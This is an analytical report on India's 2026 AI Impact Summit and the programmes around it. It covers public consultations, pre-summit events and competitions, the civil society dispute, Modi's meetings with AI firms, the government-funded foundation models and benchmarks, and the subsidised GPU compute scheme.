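Governments could take part with little effort. For the access group's first meeting, a government only had to register a delegate for the video call. Written comments were optional, and delegates could follow the January meetings remotely. Membership did not commit a government to the result. The access group's charter gained 25 endorsements from countries and international organisations, and 22 countries endorsed the safety group's guidance note. The Global AI Impact Commons, which asked governments for a documented success,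 opened with stories from about a third of the number of countries that the press office said had engaged.

The low threshold helped smaller governments, which could attend without paying for flights or making commitments. Following the whole process was much harder, because the groups met in six Indian cities between 5 and 20 January on subjects from electricity to scientific publishing. A government with one official for AI policy could hardly have prepared for more than one or two of these meetings.

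## How people outside government took part before the summit

Only governments and international organisations belonged to the working groups, but citizens, companies, universities and charities could instead answer a public consultation, send comments to a working group, host an officially recognised event or enter a competition. Many thousands of people did so, but there is little sign that their participation changed the texts governments adopted in February.

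### The public consultation of June 2025

The consultation on MyGov, open from 6 to 30 June 2025, invited comments from citizens, students, researchers, start-ups and civil society, promising that their feedback would "help shape the themes, focus areas, and key deliverables" of the summit. The page shows 645 submissions, but fewer people took part, since one contributor's proposal, which included an impact-assessment tool modelled on Canada's, appears three times.

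The suggestions varied widely in quality. The Future of Privacy Forum, an international non-profit, proposed three themes, including privacy-protecting technologies and the governance of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A co-founder of a legal start-up in Bengaluru asked for a track on the backlog in the courts and attached a page about the company's products. One comment on the English version of the MyGov page was just a list of six technical fields. A comment in Hindi contains a call for policy in the public interest, followed by an offer to adapt the text for education, health or jobs, so its sender had probably pasted in a chatbot's whole answer.

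The government did not reply to the comments or summarise them on the page. The seven themes were probably in place by 11 August, when the period for recognised events began. That was about six weeks after the consultation closed, long enough to read 645 short comments. But most of the visible ones asked for things India would probably have chosen anyway, such as skills, ethics, and AI for farming and health care.

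### Comments and meetings with the chairs

Each working group's page also had a comment form. The economic growth group's form, on IndiaAI's website, allowed 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. It had no information on who would read the comments, by when, or whether anyone would answer. It was less open than the June consultation, where people could see what others had sent.

The original plan gave outsiders a larger part. The working groups were still meant to be "multi-stakeholder" and to create the summit's outcomes jointly, according to *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring from the summer of 2025. Consultations with the chairs partly made up for the change. The Indian non-profit IT for Change reports in *AI development in India* that it took part in three of them, on human capital, resilience and access to AI resources. The consultations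 were probably the most useful channel for civil society, because the chairs were in charge of the drafts. IT for Change does not describe what it asked for or what the chairs accepted.

Some organisations had met the IndiaAI Mission much earlier. On 25 June 2025, while the public consultation was still open, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi held a closed meeting with a UN office during the Internet Governance Forum in Norway. People from civil society, universities and industry talked with the mission about the lessons of earlier summits and how to make the next one more inclusive.

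### How an event gained official status

Most outside organisations took part by holding pre-summit events. Under IndiaAI's *Call for Proposals*, government agencies, universities, international organisations, companies, non-profits, think tanks and industry or professional associations could apply to hold one. The list does not include trade unions, although a union could perhaps have applied as a civil society organisation.

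Applicants filled in an online form describing their proposed event, its venue and its connection to the summit's themes. IndiaAI considered the host's experience, the originality of the idea, the range of participants and the likely effect, especially in the Global South. It reviewed proposals as they arrived and did not promise an answer before the event's planned date. Events had to take place in person or in hybrid form between 11 August 2025 and 31 January 2026.

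Approved hosts could use the summit's logo but normally paid for everything themselves. In exceptional cases IndiaAI would contribute up to 200,000 rupees (roughly $2,300) for an event in India, or 500,000 rupees for one abroad. It paid only after the event, once it had received the host's report and receipts. A small charity therefore had to cover the expenses up front, and the ban on fully virtual events ruled out the cheapest format. These rules worked against the call's aim of bringing in people who are often left out of AI discussions.

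Hosts had to send in a summary report within seven days, and IndiaAI could publish it. On its web page for the call, IndiaAI said hosts could "play an active role in shaping the Summit's deliberations and outcomes". But under the detailed terms, accepting a report did not commit the government to anything, and official status did not mean that the government endorsed the event.

### How many events, where and by whom

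The programme grew quickly. AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to Focus on Democratizing AI* gives an early total of about 300 events, including 57 in more than 25 countries outside India. Krishnan later counted more than 480, with 83 international events in 30 countries. In both counts, more than four in five events were in India. By early February, according to a second report in AI Spectrum India, the organisers had received over 1,300 proposals and hosts had held more than 500 events.

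The totals are not broken down by host, but the economic growth group's page gives some idea of who the hosts were. It lists 26 events, mostly from before mid-November. Non-profits and think tanks ran about twelve of them, companies and industry associations seven, and universities and colleges three. The IndiaAI Mission and Software Technology Parks of India, two of the bodies organising the summit, ran the other four, so the official total includes some of the government's own meetings.

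The events differed widely in size and purpose:

- In London, the Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, held a closed round table on 13 November for about 20 leaders from government, industry, universities and philanthropy. They discussed cooperation between Britain and India.
- In Nairobi, about 80 people from education technology firms, charities, funders and international agencies met from 11 to 13 November. They looked for useful applications of AI in African schools, and the host, Fab Inc, expected some of them to pledge to run pilots.
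- In Cape Town, the Digital Impact Alliance held a workshop on 5 November about combining AI with digital public infrastructure. It planned a white paper and a roadmap.
- In Bengaluru, the chip company Qualcomm's forum in October drew more than 1,300 people and emphasised AI that runs directly on devices, a market for its chips.

Official events included both policy discussions and corporate showcases, and some hosts had closer links to the government than others. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* describes an official event in December that the think tank organised with the foreign ministry and that had over 200 participants in its closed sessions.

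One group of events had a clear plan for using what people said. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that promotes free expression and privacy in technology, worked with the Centre for Communication Governance on meetings in six cities. The summit's organisers officially recognised at least three of them, in Buenos Aires, Cape Town and New Delhi. The two organisations combined the findings in one document, which they planned to use at a meeting they were holding on 17 February, during the summit. Even so, they had no guaranteed way to get the findings into the governments' drafts.

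### The three competitions

The competitions offered outsiders money and publicity. Press Information Bureau's *Government of India invites applications for three Global Impact Challenges* (2025) announced prizes totaling 58.5 million rupees (roughly $650,000). All three competitions accepted applications from any country between 10 and 31 October.

| Competition | Who could enter | Prizes | Applications | Finalists |
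|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for ALL | Students, researchers, professionals, companies and non-profits with a product at least ready for a pilot | Ten of 2.5 million rupees | Over 1,350 | 20 |
| AI by HER | Women, and teams led by women, with a working prototype | Ten of 2.5 million rupees | Over 800 | 30 |
| YUVAi | People aged 13 to 21, alone or in pairs, with a working prototype | Three of 1.5 million, three of 1 million and two of 500,000 rupees | Over 2,500 | 20 |

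The application figures come from NDTV's *70 Finalists From Three AI Challenges To Showcase Innovations* (2026) and The Tribune's *Ahead of India AI Impact Summit 2026, finalists announced*.

*AI for ALL*, IndiaAI's guide for applicants, describes two rounds of judging. Evaluators first scored written applications on the problem and the reason for using AI, technical feasibility, the business model, the team and the likely impact. Shortlisted applicants could then present their work to a jury of AI specialists, experts in the relevant field and venture capitalists. A startup probably had an advantage over a charity offering a free service, because the jury included investors and applications were scored on their revenue plans.

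AI by HER used much the same process. It was organised by the Women Entrepreneurship Platform, part of the government think tank NITI Aayog. IndiaAI's *AI by HER* counts a company as "women-led" if a woman is a founder, holds a top executive post or leads its technical, product or business work. IANS's *Summit should establish India as leading AI player globally* quotes Anna Roy of NITI Aayog calling the process "completely anonymous". If she meant that the judges did not know who the applicants were, only part of the process could have been anonymous, since the criteria included the team's experience and finalists had to present in person.

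YUVAi put more emphasis on teaching. According to IndiaAI, shortlisted entrants attended a ten-day online course, improved their projects with mentors and resubmitted them by 7 December. The judges then interviewed the best entrants online. Inclusion and the responsible use of AI were among the eight judging criteria, which had no separate score for a business model.

The organisers had promised to name the finalists by 31 December but published the list on 15 February, the day before the summit opened. Indian teams took 15 of the 20 places in both AI for ALL and YUVAi. Without a breakdown of applications by country, readers cannot tell whether the judges favoured Indian entries or received more of them. The Press Information Bureau's list includes none of the twelve companies that early reports had linked to AI for ALL.

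Many finalists fitted the aim of social benefit well, including a portable device for cervical cancer screening and a Kenyan tool for diagnosing crop problems. The AI by HER list also included a generator of personalised videos, a sales agent for online shops and a hiring platform, Zeko AI, which was among the winners. The organisers presented the prizes on the summit's second day, and People Matters' *Zeko AI secures global recognition for enterprise talent intelligence* reports 28 awards, the number planned. NITI Aayog also announced training and mentoring for 150 shortlisted women-led start-ups, including some that did not win.

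### The dispute over civil society's place

None of these competitions gave entrants a say in policy, and critics thought the summit also gave civil society too little influence. The AI Now Institute (2026) argued in January that the whole series of summits had this problem. The summits were usually by invitation only, and their second day was for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants.

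Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* criticised the New Delhi summit for giving company heads their own round table alongside the leaders' plenary, while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable forum. The article also estimated that Indian public bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of the sessions, multinational companies and industry associations another 35 per cent, and everyone else about a quarter.

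The organisers argued that they had consulted widely. According to AI Spectrum India, they said the summit's themes reflected over 600 responses from citizens, consultations with more than 500 organisations, and discussions in cities including Oslo, Tokyo and New York. Civil society organisations could also apply to host sessions at the summit. But this does not address the complaint about access to leaders, because an organisation can send in a comment and host a panel without meeting a head of government.

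The critics were right about the programme but exaggerated in claiming that it gave companies the same standing as governments. Companies did not adopt the declaration, and they had no greater formal right than charities to join the working groups. Their advantage was that they could speak to leaders directly, which can matter more than a formal role.

Earlier summits had not been very open either. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* calls the Bletchley Park summit exclusive, though some civil society organisations joined discussions there with ministers and the heads of the largest AI companies. A panel of 11 members of the public also followed a parallel series of events and made recommendations. A few critics had better access to those in power at Bletchley than in New Delhi, although far more people took part in New Delhi.

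### Whether outside input reached a final text

No public record appears to connect any passage in the leaders' declaration to a comment, an event report or a meeting with a chair. Similar wording would not prove influence, because the themes were so broad that almost any suggestion would match one. Checking whether the declaration contains specific requests would be a better test.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) made several proposals, based on a workshop in September. One was a clause in the declaration committing signatories to open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), culturally representative datasets and responsible licensing. The final declaration supported wider access to AI, but access was already one of the summit's seven themes before the workshop. The declaration was also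 non-binding, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so it fell short of the firm commitment the paper proposed.

Oxford also asked for a report, led by developing countries, on the benefits and harms of AI systems already in use. The Global AI Impact Commons partly covers the benefits but not the harms, and there is no evidence that Oxford's proposal influenced it.

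Human rights organisations had even less success. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* welcomes the declaration's attention to access and locally useful innovation but finds that it falls short on human rights. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable rules on AI uses such as predictive policing and biometric surveillance.

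A larger role for civil society might not have led to binding rules. Civil society had seats in the governance group for the Paris summit, which produced none either. The main obstacle was probably that governments were reluctant to accept prescriptive texts, a reluctance Ravindran had also encountered in the safety group.

Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that company leaders' claims go unchallenged when civil society is not actively involved. It gives the example of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who played down AI's energy use at the summit by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy.

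The Global Network Initiative wants civil society and academics to help set the agenda and make decisions before the Geneva summit in 2027. A more modest reform would be to publish the comments with a short reply to each main proposal. Governments could still reject proposals, but they would have to explain why.

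## Modi's January meetings with Indian AI companies

Indian AI companies met Prime Minister Modi before the summit, while civil society groups had little access to leaders. On 8 January 2026 he met twelve developers of Indian AI models at his residence in New Delhi, and on 29 January he met the heads of larger technology companies there. The government was already supporting the twelve developers, but only a few of them had released a model under its programme by the summer.

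### The round table of 8 January

Modi chaired the first meeting, which IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw and his deputy, Jitin Prasada, also attended. According to PMIndia, the website of the Prime Minister's Office, the companies presented work on language models, speech, video, 3D images for online shops, engineering simulations, new materials and medical diagnosis. They praised the government's commitment to AI and told Modi that the centre of gravity of AI was beginning to shift towards India.

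Their reasons were India's large pool of talent, growing computing capacity and rising domestic demand, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian AI Startups Pitch Global Ambitions Ahead of AI Impact Summit*. Some founders said Indian companies were moving on from building applications on foreign models and wanted their own models, which could work in local languages and on tight budgets. In January this was still mostly an ambition. Sarvam's most recent language model had 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size), and BharatGen's had 2.9 billion.

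Modi asked for models that were ethical, unbiased and transparent, that protected people's data, and that promoted regional languages and local content. He thought India could promote "affordable AI, inclusive AI, and frugal innovation" around the world. His slogan was "Made in India, Made for the World".

The two halves of the slogan are harder to combine than they appear. A model unusually good at Odia or Santali has few customers outside India, and in English it has to compete with American and Chinese models. Low prices and methods for training models on languages with little written text would appeal more to customers abroad.

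Modi also promised the companies full government support in making their models succeed. The official statement gives no sum, deadline or conditions. The government had already chosen all twelve companies for support months earlier.

### The twelve companies

The table shows what each company had agreed to build when the government selected it. It draws on the Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) for the first four companies selected and on Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025) for the other eight. A dash means that support is unconfirmed.

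| Company | Planned model | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Avataar | Models of up to 70 billion parameters for farming, health care and government | — |
| BharatGen | Text, speech and image model of up to 1 trillion parameters | 9.89 billion rupees (about $110 million) |
| Fractal | Reasoning model of up to 70 billion parameters for science and medicine | 346 million rupees |
| Gan | Text-to-speech model with 70 billion parameters | — |
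| Genloop | Three small language models with 2 billion parameters each | — |
| Gnani | Voice model with 14 billion parameters | Subsidised GPUs |
| Intellihealth | Model with 20 billion parameters that reads brain signals to screen for neurological disorders | — |
| Sarvam | Open-source language model with 120 billion parameters for public services | 2.47 billion rupees, including GPUs |
| Shodh AI | Model with 7 billion parameters for discovering materials | — |
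| Soket AI | Open-source language model with 120 billion parameters for defence, health care and education | — |
| Tech Mahindra | Model with 8 billion parameters for Hindi dialects and other Indian languages | 10.6 million rupees |
| Zenteiq | Model for engineering and scientific computing | — |

The official statement calls all twelve "start-ups", which is wrong for at least three of them. Tech Mahindra is one of India's largest IT services companies, and Fractal is an established data analytics firm. BharatGen is a government-backed consortium led by IIT Bombay, and The Tribune lists nine universities and institutes among its members. BharatGen received about two-thirds of the 15 billion rupees the ministry had allocated, more than 900 times the 10.6 million rupees (about $120,000) that Tech Mahindra received. A start-up may need this kind of help to train a large model, but Tech Mahindra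 could presumably have spent that much of its own money.

The size of Sarvam's subsidy is unclear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that the company received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, with a subsidy of 987 million rupees towards a project costing 2.47 billion. That is 40 per cent, but the same article quotes someone familiar with the scheme as saying the government paid all the computing costs of foundation models. In *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), the Press Information Bureau counted the full 2.47 billion as support. Two weeks earlier, in *India AI Stack* (2026), it had put support for start-ups at up to 25 per cent of computing costs, through grants and equity. The government may have paid part of Sarvam's costs as a subsidy and the rest in return for shares, but none of these sources explains the difference.

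The companies also needed more than computing power. Soket had asked for GPUs and 145 million rupees in cash, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. Its chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, wanted the cash to collect and clean training data. He expected to get the GPUs but was unsure about the money.

### How the government chose them

The first news reports gave the wrong reason for the companies' invitation. On the afternoon of the meeting, Republic World's *PM Modi Chairs Roundtable With Indian AI Startups* (2026) cited an official statement that the twelve had qualified for AI for ALL, the summit's competition for socially useful products, and Business Today's *PM Modi calls AI startups ‘co-architects of India’s future’ at high-powered roundtable* (2026) gave the same reason. In the version of the statement now on PMIndia, they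 qualified under the "Foundation Model Pillar". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also used that wording, so the Prime Minister's Office probably corrected its text soon after releasing it.

The corrected version is the right one, because the twelve companies are exactly those that the IndiaAI Mission had selected by September 2025, before AI for ALL began taking applications on 10 October. But it still wrongly places the pillar "in the India AI Impact Summit 2026". The pillar belongs to the mission, which invited proposals for Indian foundation models on 30 January 2025, twelve days before Modi offered to host the summit.

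Start-ups, researchers and other organisations could apply. IndiaAI planned to collect proposals by the 15th of each month and assess them within a month. Its expert panel considered the team, the technical approach, the timetable, the intended uses, and whether the project could grow and pay for itself. Applicants also had to explain how they would find and prepare their data, particularly for under-represented groups and sectors, according to domain-b's *India gets into AI mode, plans to build own LLM*. Shortlisted teams then presented their plans in person.

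Successful applicants were to receive grants or computing credits as they reached agreed milestones, and equity investment later. They kept the rights to their models, but the government received a permanent licence to use them for public purposes, according to the text of the call in Janmabhumi. This is a sensible arrangement for the public, since a ministry can keep using a model even if its developer raises prices or changes strategy.

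IndiaAI received 67 proposals in the first phase and 120 in the second, according to Inc42's *Govt To ‘Pause’ Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22*. The total had reached 506 by the end of April. The government chose Sarvam that month, Soket, Gnani and Gan in May, and the remaining eight in September. By the time of Modi's meeting, it had chosen 12 proposals, or about one in 42.

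The final list combines a few large general models with many specialised ones. Vaishnaw said in September that India needed some large models but also "a thousand smaller models to solve specific problems", and he expected the specialised ones to be more effective and more in demand.

Prisha Sachdeva of the Indian think tank IMPRI worries that the process favoured established organisations. Sachdeva points out in *From Proposals to Products* that the government has not published a profile of the applicants, so outsiders cannot tell whether smaller teams applied and lost or never applied. The criteria created some of this bias by rewarding experience in building models, but a team without that experience would also have been more likely to waste scarce GPUs.

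### The meeting of 29 January

Three weeks later, Modi met a different part of the industry. According to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi interacts with CEOs and Experts working in AI Sector* (2026), the guests included the heads of the IT services companies TCS, Wipro, HCL Tech and LTI Mindtree, the software company Zoho and the telecoms and digital group Jio Platforms. The data centre operators AdaniConnex and Nxtra Data and the computer maker Netweb also took part, as did academics from IIT Madras, IIT Bombay and IIIT Hyderabad.

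Modi again called for ethical and transparent AI, but this time he spoke more about using technology than inventing it. He urged the companies to use Indian technology in key sectors, train people in AI and protect data. He also argued that India could repeat in AI the success of its payment system, UPI. The official account mentions neither regional languages nor affordable models, two of his main requests on 8 January.

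The companies said they strongly supported the goal of self-sufficiency in AI. That goal is in tension with another of Modi's requests at the meeting, that they make India "a fertile destination for all global AI efforts". A data-centre company can earn money from foreign AI firms as easily as from Indian ones, and an IT services company may prefer to build on the best model available, wherever it comes from. The companies could have helped the twelve model developers a great deal by becoming their customers, but the account records no commitment to buy from them.

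Modi held another round table on 20 February, during the summit, with 16 AI and deep-technology start-ups. The Tribune (2026) listed none of the twelve from January among the participants.

### The February launches

Vaishnaw had said in September 2025 that the models were on track for the summit. The following month, the ministry promised a national large language model sooner, by the end of 2025, according to *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance* (Bhat, 2025). The models missed that deadline, but three of the twelve developers had products ready to launch by February. Gnani introduced Vachana, a set of voice tools for Indian languages, and BharatGen and Sarvam launched language models.

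BharatGen released Param2 on 16 February, the summit's first day. It has 17 billion parameters and supports 22 Indian languages. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* describes it as a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into specialised parts and uses only some of them for each piece of text. Param2 has 64 such parts and uses 2.4 billion parameters at a time, so it needs much less computation to run than its full size suggests. BharatGen trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which a model breaks text.

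Param2 is less than 2 per cent of the size of the trillion-parameter model that BharatGen was funded to build. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, defended the smaller size in *Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI* (Padmanabhan, 2026). He has a point, since a clinic or local office needs a model it can afford to run. A more serious limit for such users is that Param2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words of English, and many official documents are longer. BharatGen still plans to build the larger model, according to Sachdeva.

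Sarvam launched two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the summit on 18 February (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*). The larger one was originally planned to have 120 billion. Sarvam then released both as open-weight models, free to download. Sarvam AI says in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained them from scratch in India, using computing power from the IndiaAI Mission.

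### How well Sarvam's models performed

Sarvam compared its larger model with three open models from 2025 of roughly similar size: GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Next-80B and GLM-4.5-Air from China. The table shows the percentage scores on six of the tests.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
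| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 25) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 | 83.3 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 59.5 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 34.5 | 57.6 |
| Multi-step tasks with tools (Tau2) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 55.0 | 53.2 |

Sarvam's model came first on one of these tests, second on four and third on one. This was a strong result for a young company, and it put India's best open model level with good foreign ones from a few months earlier. At practical programming, the model was still well behind more expensive ones such as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, also from 2025, which scored 66.6 per cent on the software repair test. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found in April that both new models beat Sarvam's previous one across its evaluations, but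 that the United States and China still led.

The models had a clearer advantage in Indian languages. Sarvam wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into 22 languages, each in its own script and in the Latin letters many Indians use for messages, for a total of 4,840 versions. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers from different models on fluency, usefulness, length and use of the right language and script. Sarvam's larger model won 90 per cent of comparisons on average, and the smaller one 89 per cent.

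These results are good evidence that the models write Indian languages well, especially as Sarvam published the prompts and other developers can repeat the test. They are weaker evidence of how well the models handle everyday use in India, because a question translated from English may differ from what a farmer in Odisha would ask, and an AI judge may miss mistakes a native speaker would notice.

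Sarvam also reduced the number of tokens its models need for each word in Indian languages. A model's running cost depends largely on how many tokens it processes, so this makes it cheaper to serve people who write in those languages. Of the improvements Sarvam reported, this one probably did the most to meet Modi's request for affordable and inclusive AI.

The company did less to show that its models were unbiased. It trained them to respond safely to risky requests, including some specific to India, and to attempts to get around their safeguards. But its main benchmark tables include mathematics scores and no test of safety or bias, so a ministry choosing between models could not use them to compare how the models treat different castes or religions.

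### Where the companies stood in late 2026

By July 2026, the programme had grown to 20 proposed models, 12 large and 8 small, Vaishnaw told parliament in a reply reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Developers had released five, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. These were probably Sarvam's two models, Param2, a speech model from Gnani and a video generator from Avataar. If so, eight of the twelve companies had not released a model under the programme ten months after the government finished choosing them. Avataar's video generator was also very different from the farming and health care models the government had selected the company to build.

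There was little evidence that the new models were widely used. Param2's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed about 37,600 downloads in June, according to BharatGen, but a download may be no more than a quick test. Sachdeva found few public figures on adoption by government offices or companies. Sarvam had the most promising route to a large number of users, through an agreement with the authority that runs the Aadhaar identity scheme to provide voice services and fraud alerts in ten languages.

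Sarvam was also the most visible commercial success of the twelve. In June it announced that it had raised $234 million in the first part of a funding round, according to Techkoll's *Sarvam har fått statligt stöd och hämtat 234 miljoner dollar* (2026). The next month it announced plans for a model with more than a trillion parameters at about a fifth of the price of foreign rivals, Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. In November it hired the former head of Google Cloud in India as its president. Its main test, according to Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026), was turning its research into a sustainable global business.

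Sarvam released an improved version of its larger February model on 22 November. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it matches Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on Sarvam's benchmarks at less than a fifth of the price. A million tokens of output, or several hundred thousand words of English, costs 25 rupees (less than 30 US cents). Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper, lighter models, so Sarvam was competing on price and Indian languages rather than trying to build the most capable models. This is probably the right approach for most of the public services Modi had in mind.

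Further government funding was less certain than Modi's promise of full support suggested. The Hindi newspaper Patrika reported in October that the IndiaAI Mission's budget for 2026–27 was 10 billion rupees, half the previous year's. The newspaper argued that India was prioritizing hosting foreign companies' AI over building its own models.

Sarvam showed how difficult self-sufficiency was. On 17 November its co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that dependence on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Two days later, *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) discussed the company's decision to offer Chinese models as well as its own. The two positions are compatible if Sarvam runs the Chinese models on computers in India, because customers' data can then stay in the country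 and a foreign supplier cannot simply switch the service off. But Sarvam's customers would still depend on developers in China for new versions of those models.

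## Affordable access to computing power, data and models

Sarvam could train its models because the Indian government helped pay for the computing. Developers in many poorer countries have no such help. The working group on Democratizing AI Resources, which India chaired with Egypt and Kenya, was supposed to find a solution, but its charter offers other countries principles and no computing time or money. India made computing cheap for its own start-ups and researchers, yet by October 2026 it had more GPUs than they were using.

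### What the issue note asked

The secretariat's issue note described compute, data, models and talent as concentrated in a few countries but gave no figures. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports that two IndiaAI officials later wrote that high-income countries host 86 per cent of the world's top high-performance computing systems, while low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of data-centre capacity. Access is also uneven within India. W.Media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI* quotes a white paper by the government's scientific adviser, which found AI resources concentrated in "a handful of global firms and urban hubs".

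The Government of India also told the group that wider access would benefit everyone. It argued that supply chains would be sturdier if more countries developed AI, and that data from more places would make models less biased and open new markets. It added that spreading computing hubs around the world would reduce "carbon concentration" in existing clusters. This last argument is the weakest, because moving a data centre cuts emissions only if the new site has cleaner power.

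The secretariat then asked governments three questions:

- How can international cooperation make the basic resources of AI more available and affordable, particularly for the Global South?
- What practical ways are there to pool and share AI infrastructure?
- What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to support access to models and infrastructure?

Only the last question comes close to addressing who pays, and the secretariat suggested no sums. It preferred to treat AI resources as shared public goods. Economists usually reserve that term for things that one person can use without leaving less for others and that are hard to stop anyone from using, and an hour on a GPU meets neither condition.

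### Why UPI was cheap to extend

Indian officials' favourite precedent was UPI. Most people who joined already had a phone and a bank account. The system passes a short instruction between banks, which adjust two balances, so a new user adds very little to its running costs. Each new user also makes UPI more useful to the others, because they can pay one more person.

Neither advantage applies to GPUs, because teams can't use the same chips at the same time, so each new user makes the queue longer when chips are scarce. The chips also age quickly. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) estimates that a GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight.

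Vaishnaw said at the summit that India shares its digital public infrastructure with the world without royalties, according to *India to add 20,000 GPUs in a week* (2026). India can afford this with software because another copy costs almost nothing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a public infrastructure for AI modelled on UPI. Its examples of what to share included datasets, models and the interfaces through which programs use them, but not chips.

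A compute scheme can still be organised like UPI, as India's roughly is, with common rules and one point of entry to many competing private companies.

### How the subsidised compute scheme works

The government does not own most of the chips. In August 2024, MeitY invited cloud and data-centre companies to offer computing services to users approved by IndiaAI. Nineteen companies applied, and the ministry asked 13 to make presentations, according to the National e-Governance Division (2025). The lowest bid (L1) for each type of chip sets its price under the scheme.

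The companies offered far more than the target of 10,000 GPUs. In a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the government counted 18,693 in February 2025, of which the bidders had already installed 14,461. By March 2026 the total was 38,231, according to IANS (2026). Officials describe these GPUs as "onboarded", which means that a supplier has committed them to the scheme, but not necessarily that they are running. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* dates from when the official total was already about 34,000 and the government had chosen only four model developers.

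Students, researchers, start-ups, small businesses and government bodies can apply through IndiaAI's compute portal. They log in with an Indian digital identity, prove they are eligible, and submit a project proposal with a cost estimate. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests. Users must start within 30 days of approval and pay the supplier whatever the subsidy does not cover.

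The government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users, and sometimes more for foundation models, according to a second reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025). The advertised price is 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) per GPU-hour. This is probably an average across all types of chip after the subsidy, since 40 per cent off the early average bid of 115 rupees leaves 69. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, puts 65 rupees at "nearly one third" of the global average cost. The scientific adviser's white paper put the price at under 100 rupees and half the commercial rate, according to ICTworks, a website on technology and development. Neither comparison shows how much a team would save on a particular type of chip.

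### What a training run costs

Sarvam, for example, received 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, according to press reports cited by the personal website veda.ng. If all of them ran day and night, that would be about 17.9 million GPU-hours.

According to government figures from February 2025, high-end GPUs cost an average of 150 rupees an hour under the scheme. This was 47 per cent below the market price, which implies a commercial price of about 283 rupees.

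| Price basis, February 2025 | Rupees per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rate | 283 | 5.08 billion rupees (about $56 million) |
| Scheme rate before subsidy | 150 | 2.69 billion rupees (about $30 million) |
| User's share after a 40 per cent subsidy | 90 | 1.61 billion rupees (about $18 million) |

The user would save almost 3.5 billion rupees, more than two-thirds of it from the low bids and the rest from public money. Sarvam's reported bill for its chips was 2.47 billion rupees, or about 138 rupees per chip per hour, so the calculation is close to what a real customer was charged. The true saving was probably smaller, because a customer renting thousands of chips could have negotiated a discount on the commercial price.

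Even the subsidised price is far more than a university department can afford, but few users need a run this large. Adapting an existing model on eight GPUs for 26 days would cost about 450,000 rupees ($5,000) at the same subsidised rate. For small teams, the scheme makes the most difference on jobs of this size.

### Cheap chips without enough users

By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,000 GPUs running at once would provide that many hours in about ten days. The figure understates demand because it cannot include all of Sarvam's allocation, which alone was almost twice as large. It also counts hours approved rather than hours used.

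Better evidence of low demand came in October, when a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government planned to encourage suppliers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates, which would keep them profitable until Indian demand grew.

The users also differed somewhat from those the publicity emphasised. Of the 190 projects approved by March, 78 belonged to government entities, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and only 27 to academics and researchers, according to IANS.

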